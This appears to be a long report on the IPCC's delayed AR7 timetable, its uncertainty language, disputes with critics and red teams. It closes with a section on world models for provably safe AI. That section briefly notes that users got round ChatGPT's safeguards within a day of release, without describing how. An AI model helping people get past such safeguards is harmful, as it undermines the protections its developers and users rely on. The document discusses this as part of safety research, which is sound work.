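Governments have not agreed when AR7's three working group reports should appear. The cycle began in July 2023, and in January 2024 governments scheduled the synthesis report for 2029 (Keating, *Q&A*, 2026). The October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa was the sixth in a row to end without dates for the working group reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) of 20 October.

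The argument is about the global stocktake, the Paris Agreement's review of collective progress, which ends at a UN summit in late 2028. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four timetables still under consideration in Addis Ababa.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
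| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports in 2028. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted. They argue that a longer schedule would protect scientific rigour, ease the burden of review, leave time to fill research gaps and let more countries take part (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*). Bomzan, who writes for the Third World Network, a group of non-governmental observers, adds that the IPCC selected authors only in August 2025, which leaves them less than three years.

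These are real difficulties, particularly for a small ministry that has to review thousands of pages. But a late report also harms vulnerable countries. An envoy from a Pacific island state told Carbon Brief that the delay was a "travesty" because people there needed the science to save lives.

The table suggests that both sides have overstated the stakes. Even the fastest options would deliver only the physical science report before the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, although all three reports would be ready for the closing summit. The physical science report is due in April or May 2028 under every option, so choosing a slower one would not give climate scientists more time to analyse the late CMIP7 simulations.

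The dispute spread to the budget because some countries objected to spending plans they thought favoured one timetable. Scientists working on the reports warned about both problems in an open letter, which Berwyn (2026) covered in *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*. Without an agreed budget for 2027, the IPCC's secretariat could not have paid for staff work or authors' meetings, even with the money it had.

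Governments settled on a partial budget on 4 December, after three days of online talks. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, called it a "severe compromise", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) of 7 December. More than 30 African countries had warned that unreliable electricity and internet connections would make it hard to participate, and a negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten managed to. A meeting without most African countries undermines the main argument for approval, which is that every government has had a say.

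The governments again postponed their decision on the timetable, until their next in-person meeting. Skea had said in April that all the reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026. If he was right, at least one report will miss the stocktake.

In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC and dozens of other international bodies. American scientists can still become authors, because observer organisations may nominate them. But the US government has given up its part in approving the summaries, and so does not take on whatever commitment approval creates.

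### Too many papers to read

Authors also have to keep up with a rapidly growing literature. Al Khourdajie (2025), in *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments*, reports an estimate that the first IPCC assessment cited 60% of published climate studies and AR6 only about 15%. Authors may have become more selective, but they still have to find papers before they can choose among them. If the 66,000 articles cited in AR6 were 15% of the total, there were roughly 440,000 to consider, or more than 500 for each author.

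Machine learning can help experts find relevant papers. The experts label a sample of papers as relevant or irrelevant, and a program learns from the labels and ranks the rest. The experts then read the papers at the top of the list, and the program uses their decisions to improve the next ranking. They can also estimate how many relevant papers the program misses by reading a random sample of those it rejects. If it rejects 100,000 papers and five in a sample of 500 are relevant, it has probably missed about 1,000.

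Using AI to assess the papers is more contentious. Al Khourdajie argued in September 2025 that AI tools could not judge the quality of a study or weigh conflicting findings, and sometimes misrepresented their sources. AI tools have improved quickly since then, so those limitations are a poor basis for deciding how to write reports due in 2028 or 2029.

In *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* (2026), Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues object that even a better AI system might write an accurate synthesis without producing the agreement that hundreds of researchers, and then governments, reach by arguing over the evidence.

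Avoiding AI also has risks. Buck and colleagues expect that outside groups could use it to write "shadow versions" of a report from the same literature, then accuse the IPCC of leaving things out. They ask whether each chapter team should produce its own AI version and justify any differences between that version and the chapter, though they worry that this would exhaust and demoralise authors. The comparison would still be a useful check for omissions, especially if the teams published their reasons.

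A comprehensive policy on AI would need the consensus of governments, which have not managed to agree on a timetable. People are already using chatbots to explain the IPCC's text. Buck and colleagues warn that the answers can leave out the carefully chosen terms that IPCC authors use to say how sure they are.

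## Stating uncertainty so that readers understand it

IPCC authors take terms such as "likely" and "high confidence" from fixed scales. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues set out these scales for AR5 in the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010), and the IPCC kept them for AR6.

### From evidence to a term

An author team first rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. The team then uses these ratings to choose a level of confidence, on a five-step scale from very low to very high, without a set formula. More evidence and more agreement should mean more confidence, but two teams may assign different levels to the same combination of ratings. Each team must explain its reasoning in the chapter, in what the note calls a traceable account.

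If the team can also estimate a probability, from statistics, model runs or expert judgement, it can use a likelihood term.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors sometimes add "extremely likely" (95–100%) and "more likely than not" (above 50%). The ranges overlap, so an event with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely". Authors should not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

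Allan, Arias and colleagues, in *Summary for Policymakers*, the summary of AR6's physical science report, use every level of this scheme.

| What the authors could state | Example from AR6 | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | Human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | "Unequivocal" |
| A probability | Human influence is the main driver of glacier retreat since the 1990s | Very likely |
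| Confidence only | Human influence contributed to the loss of oxygen from the upper ocean | Medium confidence |
| The state of the evidence only | Human influence on the loss of Antarctic ice | Limited evidence, medium agreement |

### What a likely range leaves out

AR6 gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C for equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS), with high confidence. Confidence was high because there were several lines of evidence (robust evidence) and they pointed to similar values (high agreement). AR6 could also calculate probabilities, so it could add the likelihood term "likely".

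"Likely" means there is at least a 66% chance that the true ECS lies between 2.5 and 4 °C. That leaves up to a 34% chance that it lies outside this range. If the full 34% is split evenly between the two sides, the chance of an ECS above 4 °C is about 17%, roughly the same as rolling a six with one die. A planner who treats 4 °C as the worst case is therefore ignoring a substantial risk.

The probability behind a likelihood term often depends on judgement as well as calculation. AR5 described the range that contained 90% of the CMIP5 models' projections of global temperature as only "likely", because the models might share errors. *Expert Judgment for Climate Change Adaptation* (Thompson, Frigg and Helgeson, 2016) argues from this example that expert judgement should also play a central part in local projections, which planners often take from models uncritically.

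Readers can also misjudge probabilities when they combine statements. Suppose a drought is likely, and a crop failure is likely if the drought occurs. If each has a probability of 66%, the chance that both happen is only 44%. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore advise authors to rate causes and effects separately.

### Whether confidence and likelihood are separate scales

Under the IPCC's 2010 note, authors should not interpret confidence as a probability. Some authors treat the confidence and likelihood scales as interchangeable, using "very high confidence" and "very likely" to express the same degree of trust in a finding. The IPCC's 2007 report (AR4) encouraged this by attaching odds to its confidence levels, such as "about 8 out of 10 chance". The 2010 note dropped these odds.

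Other authors use confidence to describe the evidence behind a probability. Someone who has tossed a coin 10,000 times and someone who has just picked up a bent coin may both put the chance of heads at 50%, but the first has much better evidence. This use of confidence is more helpful because it lets a planner see which probabilities could easily change with new research.

Authors also disagree about whether to give a likelihood when confidence is not high. Mastrandrea and colleagues say that a team should have high or very high confidence before it assigns a likelihood, and that it then need not state the confidence level. "Likely" on its own should therefore imply at least high confidence. But AR5 stated with only medium confidence that equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) was very unlikely to exceed 6 °C.

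AR5 also stated with high confidence that ECS was likely between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. That leaves at most 34% for all other values, so a reader could deduce with high confidence that the chance of exceeding 6 °C was no more than about a third. The two probabilities for this outcome, each with its own level of confidence, are compatible if confidence refers to the probability and not to the outcome. There was strong evidence that the chance was below a third and weaker evidence that it was below a tenth. The guidance note does not explain this.

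IPCC authors do not read such combinations consistently either. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, asked authors working on AR6 and its special reports in 2018 what range of probabilities each combination suggested to them.

| Combination | Authors' ranges that fell within the official one |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
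| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

This test was strict, since an author who answered "60 to 80%" for "likely" failed it, and many authors skipped questions. But the drop at medium confidence is large, and it happened because authors moved their ranges towards 50%. If some teams lower the likelihood term when the evidence is weak, while others keep the term and report medium confidence, a reader cannot tell whether the term already accounts for the weak evidence.

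### How authors have used the terms

In the survey by Kause and colleagues, 81% of physical scientists said they always or very frequently followed the guidance, compared with about half of engineers and social scientists. One social scientist complained of being "shoehorned" into language that does not suit research on human choices.

Counts of the terms show the same divide. In AR4 and AR5, the physical science reports used likelihood terms more than the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions did. In the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming, 71% of the likelihood terms came from one chapter. Of the report's authors with a background in the physical science group, 42% worked on that chapter. In the summaries of the two 2019 reports, on land and on the ocean and ice, more than 90% of the uncertainty terms were confidence levels.

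The terms have also become more frequent, rising from about four a page in AR4's summaries to about 11 in those of the 2019 special reports. Low-certainty findings are fairly common in the chapters of these special reports but nearly disappear from the summaries. Authors said in interviews that space was short and that governments would ask why the summary included something the authors were unsure of. This is understandable, but somebody who reads only the summary will think scientists have fewer open questions than the chapters suggest.

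Some of the inconsistency is due to carelessness. The land report states that large changes in land use "will likely be necessary", apparently without assigning a probability to "likely". Some authors said that they added the uncertainty terms after writing the text, once they knew which findings would appear in the chapter's executive summary.

### What readers think the words mean

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) reports an experiment in which 223 paid volunteers at the University of Illinois read 13 sentences from AR4, four of them slightly altered. The volunteers estimated the probability that each sentence was meant to convey. One group saw only the sentences. A second could also click to open the IPCC's table defining the probability terms. A third saw the official numerical range printed beside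 each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range within it.

The table shows the median answers, with the first two groups combined and the last two combined.

| Term | IPCC definition | Median without numbers in the sentence | Median with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

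Readers interpreted the extreme terms as probabilities closer to 50% than the official definitions. In a sentence about the warmth of the late twentieth century, a quarter of them thought "very likely" meant less than 70%. The table of definitions helped only a little. When readers gave a lowest and highest value for a term, both fell within the official range 13.5% of the time with the table and 6% without it. Printing numbers in the sentence worked better, reducing the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%.

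Readers had the most trouble with "very unlikely". When the sentences gave no numbers, their median estimate for it was no lower than for "unlikely". Three of the six sentences with negative terms contained a second negative, such as "very unlikely" that heatwaves "will not continue to become more frequent", which could have confused people. However, the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, so double negatives are probably not the main cause. Even when the sentences included numbers, at least half of the readers put "very unlikely" at 17% or more, so some people evidently ignore or disbelieve the numbers.

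Whether a risk is worded positively or negatively can also change how serious it seems. Mastrandrea and colleagues point out that people see a 10% chance of dying as worse than a 90% chance of surviving. They suggest that authors report both figures.

The Illinois volunteers were not typical of the public, but later surveys gave similar results. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises the largest, which collected almost 11,000 valid responses in 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read eight IPCC sentences, either with the official table or with the range beside each term. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC had intended. Printing the range beside each term brought answers closer to the definitions and led people to interpret the terms more similarly across languages.

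The size of the error still varies between countries. *Lost in translation*, a comparison of British and Chinese readers, found that the Chinese readers' interpretations differed more from the IPCC's definitions and varied more from person to person.

Readers' prior beliefs also matter, though the evidence is mixed. In the Illinois study, attitudes to climate change were not consistently related to how people interpreted the terms. In a 2012 study of a nationally representative US sample, interpretations differed with people's ideology and their views on climate change. The national sample is the better evidence because its members were more varied. Putting numbers beside the words helped people regardless of their views, so this is a better remedy than tailoring the wording to each audience.

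Budescu would go further and change the definitions to fit ordinary usage. His group calculated new boundaries from American answers and tested them on British and Australian ones. About 40% of readings matched the new definitions, a clear improvement on 26% for the IPCC's but still a minority. New definitions would also make it harder to compare a "likely" in AR7 with one in AR6. Printing the ranges avoids that problem and would add only a few characters per sentence.

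IPCC authors disagreed about whether change was needed when the multinational results appeared in 2014. Shreekant Gupta told the journalists Verma, Howgego and Padma that the IPCC should consider the study carefully. N. H. Ravindranath saw no reason to change, because none of the policymakers from 195 countries had "raised any serious objection". The lack of objections is weak evidence that policymakers understood the terms, since people who misread a word rarely know it. AR6's physical science summary still printed most of its likelihood terms without the probability ranges they stand for.

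### Whether the statements are calibrated

Readers who know the definitions still need to know whether the stated probabilities are right. Forecasts are calibrated if events occur about as often as the forecaster says. Of 100 independent events each given a probability of 90%, about 90 should happen.

IPCC statements are difficult to test in this way. Many concern 2100, or depend on an emissions scenario that the world will not follow exactly. Others concern causes, such as how much people have contributed to the retreat of glaciers, and nobody can observe an Earth without people for comparison. Some events are defined too vaguely to score. AR4 called a "large abrupt transition" in the Atlantic circulation very unlikely this century, but scientists could disagree about which changes count as large and abrupt. Budescu and colleagues recommend using probabilities mainly for precisely defined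 events.

A few statements will become testable. Kause and colleagues quote one from AR5, that average global temperature in 2016–2035 is very unlikely to be more than 1.5 °C above its 1850–1900 level. According to Allan and colleagues, the decade 2011–2020 was 1.09 °C above that level and 0.19 °C warmer than 2003–2012, eight years earlier. The midpoint of 2016–2035 is ten years after that of 2011–2020, so warming at the same rate would give about 1.33 °C. The statement would fail only if the planet warmed by more than 0.41 °C in those ten years, instead of 0.24 °C. Better methods and data had already raised AR6's estimate of past warming by about 0.1 °C, so the choice of dataset could also affect a close result.

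One success would show little, because an event with a 30% chance usually doesn't happen either. Even 20 independent "very likely" statements would be a weak test, because if each had a true probability of 90%, there would still be a 13% chance that four or more failed. IPCC statements also aren't independent, since an error in estimated climate sensitivity would affect many of them. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub could check its ranges only because it had thousands of outcomes to compare them with.

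The definitions make testing even harder because "likely" covers everything from 66 to 100%. Authors would be within the definition even if every "likely" statement came true, so a test could reveal overconfidence but not excessive caution. The non-overlapping ranges Budescu proposed, such as 60 to 85% for "likely", would allow a test for both.

Scientists can check old statements against later assessments, which draw on more evidence. AR4 judged it more likely than not that human influence had increased the risk of heatwaves. AR6 called it virtually certain that hot extremes had become more frequent over most land, with high confidence that human influence was the main driver. This supports AR4's judgement, but a later assessment is not an independent outcome, and its authors know what the earlier one said.

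Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to become overconfident in a shared view and to stay too close to earlier estimates. They suggest that each author write down a personal estimate before the discussion. The range for ECS was the same in 2013 as in 1979, which could reflect such anchoring or simply a lack of decisive evidence. If the IPCC published the individual estimates, outsiders could at least see how much the authors had disagreed. For now, readers should treat the probabilities as informed judgements whose calibration is mostly unknown.

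### Outcomes of low likelihood and high impact

Planners often need to know about outcomes outside the likely range, because a small chance of disaster can matter more than a large chance of modest damage. The 2010 note encourages authors to describe these outcomes, with numbers where possible. It reserves findings of low and very low confidence for areas of major concern.

AR6 gave such outcomes more prominence. Its physical science summary has a separate passage on ice-sheet collapse, abrupt changes in ocean circulation and warming well above the very likely range, and warns that governments cannot rule them out. The report also uses "storylines" to describe what a much hotter world would be like, without assigning precise probabilities.

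For example, AR6 gives a likely range of roughly 0.6 to 1 m for sea-level rise by 2100 under very high emissions. Its summary adds that a rise approaching 2 m, which it labels "low confidence", cannot be ruled out because scientists understand some ice-sheet processes poorly. Here "low confidence" means that the evidence is too weak to estimate how probable such a rise is, though a reader could take it to mean that the rise is improbable.

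The IPCC's statements about the Atlantic circulation have a similar problem. AR5 called a collapse this century very unlikely, meaning a probability of at most 10%. AR6 expressed medium confidence that an abrupt collapse would not happen before 2100. The new wording reflects the weakness of the evidence better, but nobody can convert medium confidence into a probability. A rough range such as 1 to 20%, with a plain warning that the evidence is weak, would be more useful than either statement to someone designing a coastal power station.

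## Answering critics

The probabilities in an IPCC report are the authors' own judgements, and nobody can yet check most of them against events. Trust in them therefore depends heavily on how institutions respond when outsiders say the scientists are wrong. Universities, journals, the IPCC and the US government have handled such challenges very differently.

### The East Anglia emails

In November 2009, a few weeks before a UN climate summit in Copenhagen, somebody copied more than 1,000 emails from a server at the University of East Anglia and put them online. The emails came from the university's Climatic Research Unit (CRU), which helps compile one of the main global temperature records. Few of them concerned climate models, but modellers test their models against that record.

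The most serious charge was that CRU's scientists had kept data from people who wanted to check their work. For years they had resisted requests for the weather-station readings behind the record, including requests under freedom of information law. Without such data, outsiders cannot find mistakes in a record. In 2008 the unit's director, Phil Jones, also asked a colleague to delete emails about AR4.

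Critics also objected to a graph that Jones prepared for the cover of a 1999 World Meteorological Organization report. Some tree-ring series imply cooling after about 1960, while thermometers show warming. Jones cut off the tree-ring data and continued the curve with thermometer readings, without making this clear on the graph.

A House of Commons committee and two panels appointed by the university reported in 2010. Ronald Oxburgh's panel read 11 of the unit's publications and found no deliberate malpractice, though it was surprised that the scientists had not worked more closely with statisticians. Muir Russell's panel accepted that the scientists were honest and found nothing that undermined the IPCC's conclusions. But it called the 1999 graph misleading and criticised the unit and the university for a consistent lack of openness. The UK's information commissioner found that the university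 had mishandled one request for information. Nobody faced prosecution for deleting emails, because the six-month time limit had passed.

Russell's panel also downloaded station readings from public archives, wrote its own program in under two days and got a temperature curve much like CRU's. This was better evidence than any testimony about integrity, because it did not require anyone to trust CRU. Critics had more reason to complain about the panels' independence, since the university had chosen both and Russell's never asked Jones whether he had deleted emails.

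In 2011, after the commissioner ruled in favour of an Oxford physicist who had asked for the data, the university published nearly all the remaining station readings. Richard Muller, a physicist who had doubted the existing temperature records, led a group, Berkeley Earth, that built a new record from many more stations. The new record showed much the same warming.

### The Himalayan glacier date

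AR4's 2007 report on impacts gave a "very high" likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. Many of these glaciers are far too thick to melt that quickly. The date came from a 2005 report by the campaign group WWF, which had taken it from a 1999 magazine article based on an interview. It may be a misreading of 2350, the date by which a 1996 study said the world's glaciers outside the polar regions might shrink by four fifths.

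Reviewers had given the authors several chances to correct the mistake. Japan's government asked how certain the claim was, one expert pointed out an inconsistency in the paragraph, and another cited research on glaciers that were growing. The authors changed little, and the review editors did not make them address the comments. The chapter covered all of Asia, and few glaciologists reviewed it. The glacier specialists working on the physical science report did not write it.

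In January 2010, almost three years after publishing its Fourth Assessment Report (AR4), the IPCC expressed regret for the report's claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The report's summaries had not repeated the date, but critics could reasonably ask how many other errors had passed the same review. The Dutch environmental assessment agency checked the 32 conclusions about regional impacts in the summaries and found no significant errors, though it wanted clearer explanations of the reasoning behind them.

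The UN and the IPCC also asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The council reported in August 2010.

| Recommendation | What the IPCC did |
|---|---|
| Adopt a conflict-of-interest policy | Adopted one in 2011 |
| Make review editors ensure that authors address comments | Gave review editors clearer duties |
| Use uncertainty terms consistently, and only with enough evidence | Issued new guidance in 2010 |
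| Limit the chair to one assessment | Agreed, but let the sitting chair finish a second |
| Create an executive committee that includes outsiders | Created one from its own office-holders |
| Appoint an executive director | Kept its existing post of secretary |

The IPCC also agreed on a procedure for investigating alleged errors. It was more willing to change its rules for authors than to let outsiders into its leadership. The rules for authors mattered more for this mistake, because a review editor who had insisted on an answer to Japan's question would probably have exposed the weak source.

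### Scafetta's test of the CMIP6 models

In *Advanced Testing of Low, Medium, and High ECS CMIP6 GCM Simulations* (2022), Nicola Scafetta of the University of Naples sorted 38 CMIP6 models by equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) and calculated how much each warmed between 1980–1990 and 2011–2021. Models with an ECS of 3 °C or less warmed by 0.58 °C on average, those between 3 and 4.5 °C by 0.76 °C, and those above 4.5 °C by 0.93 °C. ERA5, a global reconstruction of past weather, shows a warming of about 0.58 °C. Scafetta concluded that every model with an ECS above 3 °C warms too much and is unfit for prediction.

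Within days, the climate scientists Schmidt, Jones and Kennedy replied in *Issues and Errors in “Advanced Testing of Low, Medium, and High ECS”*. They objected that Scafetta had given no uncertainty for the observed warming and had averaged all of each model's runs, which removes most of the internal variability. Allowing for that variability, they put the observed warming at 0.58 ± 0.10 °C. Of the 172 individual runs they examined, 49 fell within that range. These came from 18 models, nine of which have an ECS above 3 °C.

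Scafetta had also compared models and observations place by place, using

t = |average of the simulations − observation| / (s / √N)

where s is the spread of the N simulations. A value of t above about 2 counts as a failure. As N grows, the denominator shrinks towards zero, so even a perfect model eventually fails. Suppose a perfect model's runs have a spread of 0.08 °C and the real Earth, by chance, warmed by 0.06 °C less than their average. With four runs t is 1.5 and the model passes, but with 25 runs t is 3.75 and it fails.

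Schmidt and colleagues proposed dividing by √(s² + observational error²) instead. In this example, with an observational error of 0.05 °C, the score is 0.64 however many runs there are. Their test is arguably too lenient because both terms include internal variability, but the score rises only to 0.74 if the second term includes just a small measurement error.

In the published *Reply* (2023), Scafetta argued that the ±0.10 °C was five to ten times too wide because the temperatures of 11 different years are not 11 measurements of one quantity, so their differences are not errors. For example, if two numbers are exactly 10 and 20, their average is exactly 15. Scafetta estimated the error in the 11-year average at 0.01 to 0.02 °C, and pointed out that the critics' formula gives about 0.03 °C instead of 0.1 °C when applied to monthly instead of yearly temperatures.

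Scafetta is right about how accurately we know the warming that occurred. But the test depends on how much warming the same forcing could have produced with different natural fluctuations, and better thermometers cannot reduce that uncertainty. The error estimated from monthly data is too small because one month's temperature resembles the next. Gavin Schmidt's *Scafetta comes back for more* (2022) gives a correlation of about 0.7 between months, so 132 months are equivalent to only about 23 independent ones, which raises the error to 0.08 °C.

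Scafetta (2022), in *CMIP6 GCM ensemble members versus global surface temperatures*, made a better argument with 688 individual runs. A model whose runs vary widely will nearly always have one that matches the observations, so a wide spread should not excuse an inaccurate model. This warning is fair for some models. According to RealClimate's *The Scafetta Saga* (2023), the 95% spread among runs averages 0.17 °C but reaches 0.42 °C in EC-Earth, a European model. Researchers should check whether such a model's variability is realistic, but they cannot require a model with realistic variability to match the Earth's chance fluctuations.

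Scafetta's own table also gives little support for a cut-off at 3 °C. Under intermediate emissions, CNRM-ESM2-1, with an ECS of 4.8 °C, warms by 0.62 °C, less than the 0.77 °C for NorESM2-MM, which has an ECS of 2.5 °C. Both sides agree that the most sensitive models warm too much. But a test with a margin of 0.10 °C is too weak to reject the whole group between 3 and 4.5 °C, or to show that it is right. The later satellite evidence on Earth's energy imbalance also counts against Scafetta's preferred group.

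The journal took far longer than the scientists. *Geophysical Research Letters* did not publish comments on its papers in early 2022, so the critics filed a complaint. *Comment and Reply to GRL on evaluation of CMIP6 simulations* (Scafetta, 2023) reports that the journal rejected their request for a retraction. The journal began accepting comments that December and accepted theirs in January 2023, but held it until Scafetta's reply had passed review, and published both in September. The new policy was an improvement, but waiting for the reply lets the criticised author delay publication of the criticism.

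### The Climate Working Group

In 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, chose five researchers who doubted mainstream climate assessments: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026) reports that he chose them shortly after the White House dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next National Climate Assessment.

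Their report mattered because of the endangerment finding, the 2009 decision by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that greenhouse gases threaten health and welfare. US limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles depended on it. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) explains that the EPA based the finding on assessments by the IPCC and US bodies, partly because those assessments had been rigorously reviewed.

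The group argued that climate models generally warm too much, at the surface and higher in the atmosphere, and that using them with implausibly high emissions scenarios exaggerates future warming. Part of this is correct, but climate scientists had already criticized the hot models and the misuse of high scenarios in published work, and AR6 had allowed for the hot models.

The group's working methods were much weaker than those of the assessments it criticised. Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026) quotes emails the government had to release. On 19 April 2025, an Energy Department official told the members that their "exact charge" was to update the science relevant to the endangerment finding. According to another message five days later, the EPA would wait for their work and use it in its rule. But the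 EPA told Inside Climate News that it "did not engage at all" with the group (*Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report From Its Decision to Rescind EPA*).

The members finished a draft on 27 May, less than six weeks after receiving that charge. The IPCC normally gives reviewers eight weeks just to read a first draft. Waldman (2026) reports in *Trump sidelines climate contrarians in science rollback* that scientists inside the Energy Department criticised the work. The department published the report in July and only then asked for public comments.

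A group of 85 climate scientists led by Andrew Dessler answered the report chapter by chapter and called it "not scientifically credible". Some researchers whose work the report cited also objected. Kristie Ebi, an epidemiologist, told Inside Climate News that the report correctly cited her finding that some crops grow faster with more carbon dioxide, but left out the loss of nutrients. In experiments with doubled carbon dioxide, wheat and rice lost about 10% of their protein and 30% of their B vitamins.

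The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine, which advise the US government, carried out their own assessment in a 135-page report. It concluded that the evidence linking emissions to harm had strengthened since 2009, according to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback*. This was more useful to a regulator than a list of the group's mistakes, because even a badly argued report can reach a correct conclusion.

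The Environmental Defense Fund (2025) and the Union of Concerned Scientists also went to court. US law requires federal advisory committees to meet openly, release their records and have a balanced membership. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program reports that a federal judge held in September 2025 that the group was not exempt from this law, ordered the department in December to hand over its records, and declared on 30 January 2026 that the department had violated all three requirements. The rulings concerned how the group had worked, not whether its science was right.

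The EPA's proposal to repeal the endangerment finding had cited the group 22 times. In the final rule, published on 18 February, the EPA (2026) stated that, because of concerns commenters had raised, it did not rely on the report "for any aspect" of its decision. It argued mainly that the law gave it no power to regulate greenhouse gases for their effect on the global climate, and it left the scientific questions unresolved.

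In the rule, the EPA still uses climate modelling to make a second argument, that regulation is futile. It estimates that eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from US vehicles would reduce warming in 2100 by about 0.037 °C, and calls this negligible partly because measured global temperature varied by 0.14 °C between 2016 and 2025. Like Scafetta's comparison, this one is misleading because natural fluctuations largely cancel over time, while the added warming lasts. It is fair to ask whether avoiding 0.037 °C of warming justifies the cost, but comparing it with year-to-year variability does not settle that question.

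States, cities and campaign groups have challenged the repeal in a federal appeals court. In July 2026 many of them asked the court to pause the case, arguing that the EPA had replaced the group's report with a new analysis that the public never had a chance to examine. In a blog post, *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, Menton (2026), who supports the repeal, calls the request a delaying tactic. By mid-August the parties had not begun to file their main arguments.

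### Whether to appoint a red team

In 2017, Koonin had proposed a more careful kind of challenge, in which a "red team" would write a critique of a climate assessment, a "blue team" would reply, and the two would continue the exchange in public under a neutral commission. Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, wanted to hold such a debate, but the White House stopped it.

The glacier error is the best argument for a red team. Ordinary reviewers are unpaid volunteers who comment on whatever catches their attention, and the authors decide how to respond. A team with the time and the duty to trace important claims to their sources would very likely have found the magazine article. Scientists may also be reluctant to criticize colleagues whose judgement affects their careers, and a formal assignment gives them permission to do so.

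Opponents of red teams reply that science already rewards people for showing that others are wrong. Mainstream researchers identified the hot models, overturned several emergent constraints and published the Pacific discrepancy without a red team. A debate that gives two sides equal standing can also make the evidence look evenly divided. And if a politician picks the red team, its members may share one view of the policy at stake, as happened in 2025.

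The 2025 group was a poor test of Koonin's proposal because it had no blue team and no neutral commission, but it does show that those are the parts that matter. A useful red team would consist of specialists with differing views, chosen by a body with no stake in the outcome. They would examine particular claims, and the assessment's authors would have to publish their answers before it became final. Adding such a check to IPCC review seems worth the effort for perhaps the 20 claims with the largest consequences in each report. A standing contest over whether climate science as a whole is sound does not seem worthwhile, because it would mostly repeat arguments that journals and assessments have already dealt with.

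### Effects on public trust

Surveys suggest that the 2009 emails did some damage. Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues at Yale and George Mason universities found that the share of Americans who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% in late 2008 to 57% in January 2010. Some people who had heard about the emails, mainly those with conservative or strongly individualistic views, said the story had lowered their trust in scientists. The recession and a cold winter may also have contributed to the fall.

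By 2012 the share was back to about 70%. The inquiries and the release of the data may have helped, but so may a stronger economy and a series of hot summers, and the surveys cannot separate these causes. Few members of the public probably read the inquiries' reports or the IPCC's new rules. A stronger argument for openness is that anyone who distrusted CRU could calculate the warming for themselves once the station data were public.

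## What could carry over to certifying world models for AI verification

Some AI researchers hope to prove mathematically that an AI system is safe before anyone relies on it. Such a proof would depend on a model of the world, and whoever certified that model would face much the same problem as climate scientists, who cannot test their models directly.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of proposals with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, for example that the chance of injuring someone stays below one in a million. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least bounds the probability of failure under that model.

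Ordinary testing gives weaker assurance than a proof that covers every input could, because testers may never try the input that causes harm. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A verifier can check that a program never sends a certain command by analysing the program alone. To check whether the command would hurt somebody, it also needs a world model that describes what the command does outside the computer.

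The guarantee is therefore only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps, the specification will hold in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001 per step, the guarantee is 99% over 10 steps but only 37% over 1,000, even if the proof is correct. Someone also has to estimate ε, and doing so for situations that nobody has observed is as hard as estimating the errors that all climate models share.

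The researchers grade world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read |
| 2 | A machine-learned system that generates causal models, tested by whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have proposed |
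| 3 | Causal models, perhaps written with AI, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world |

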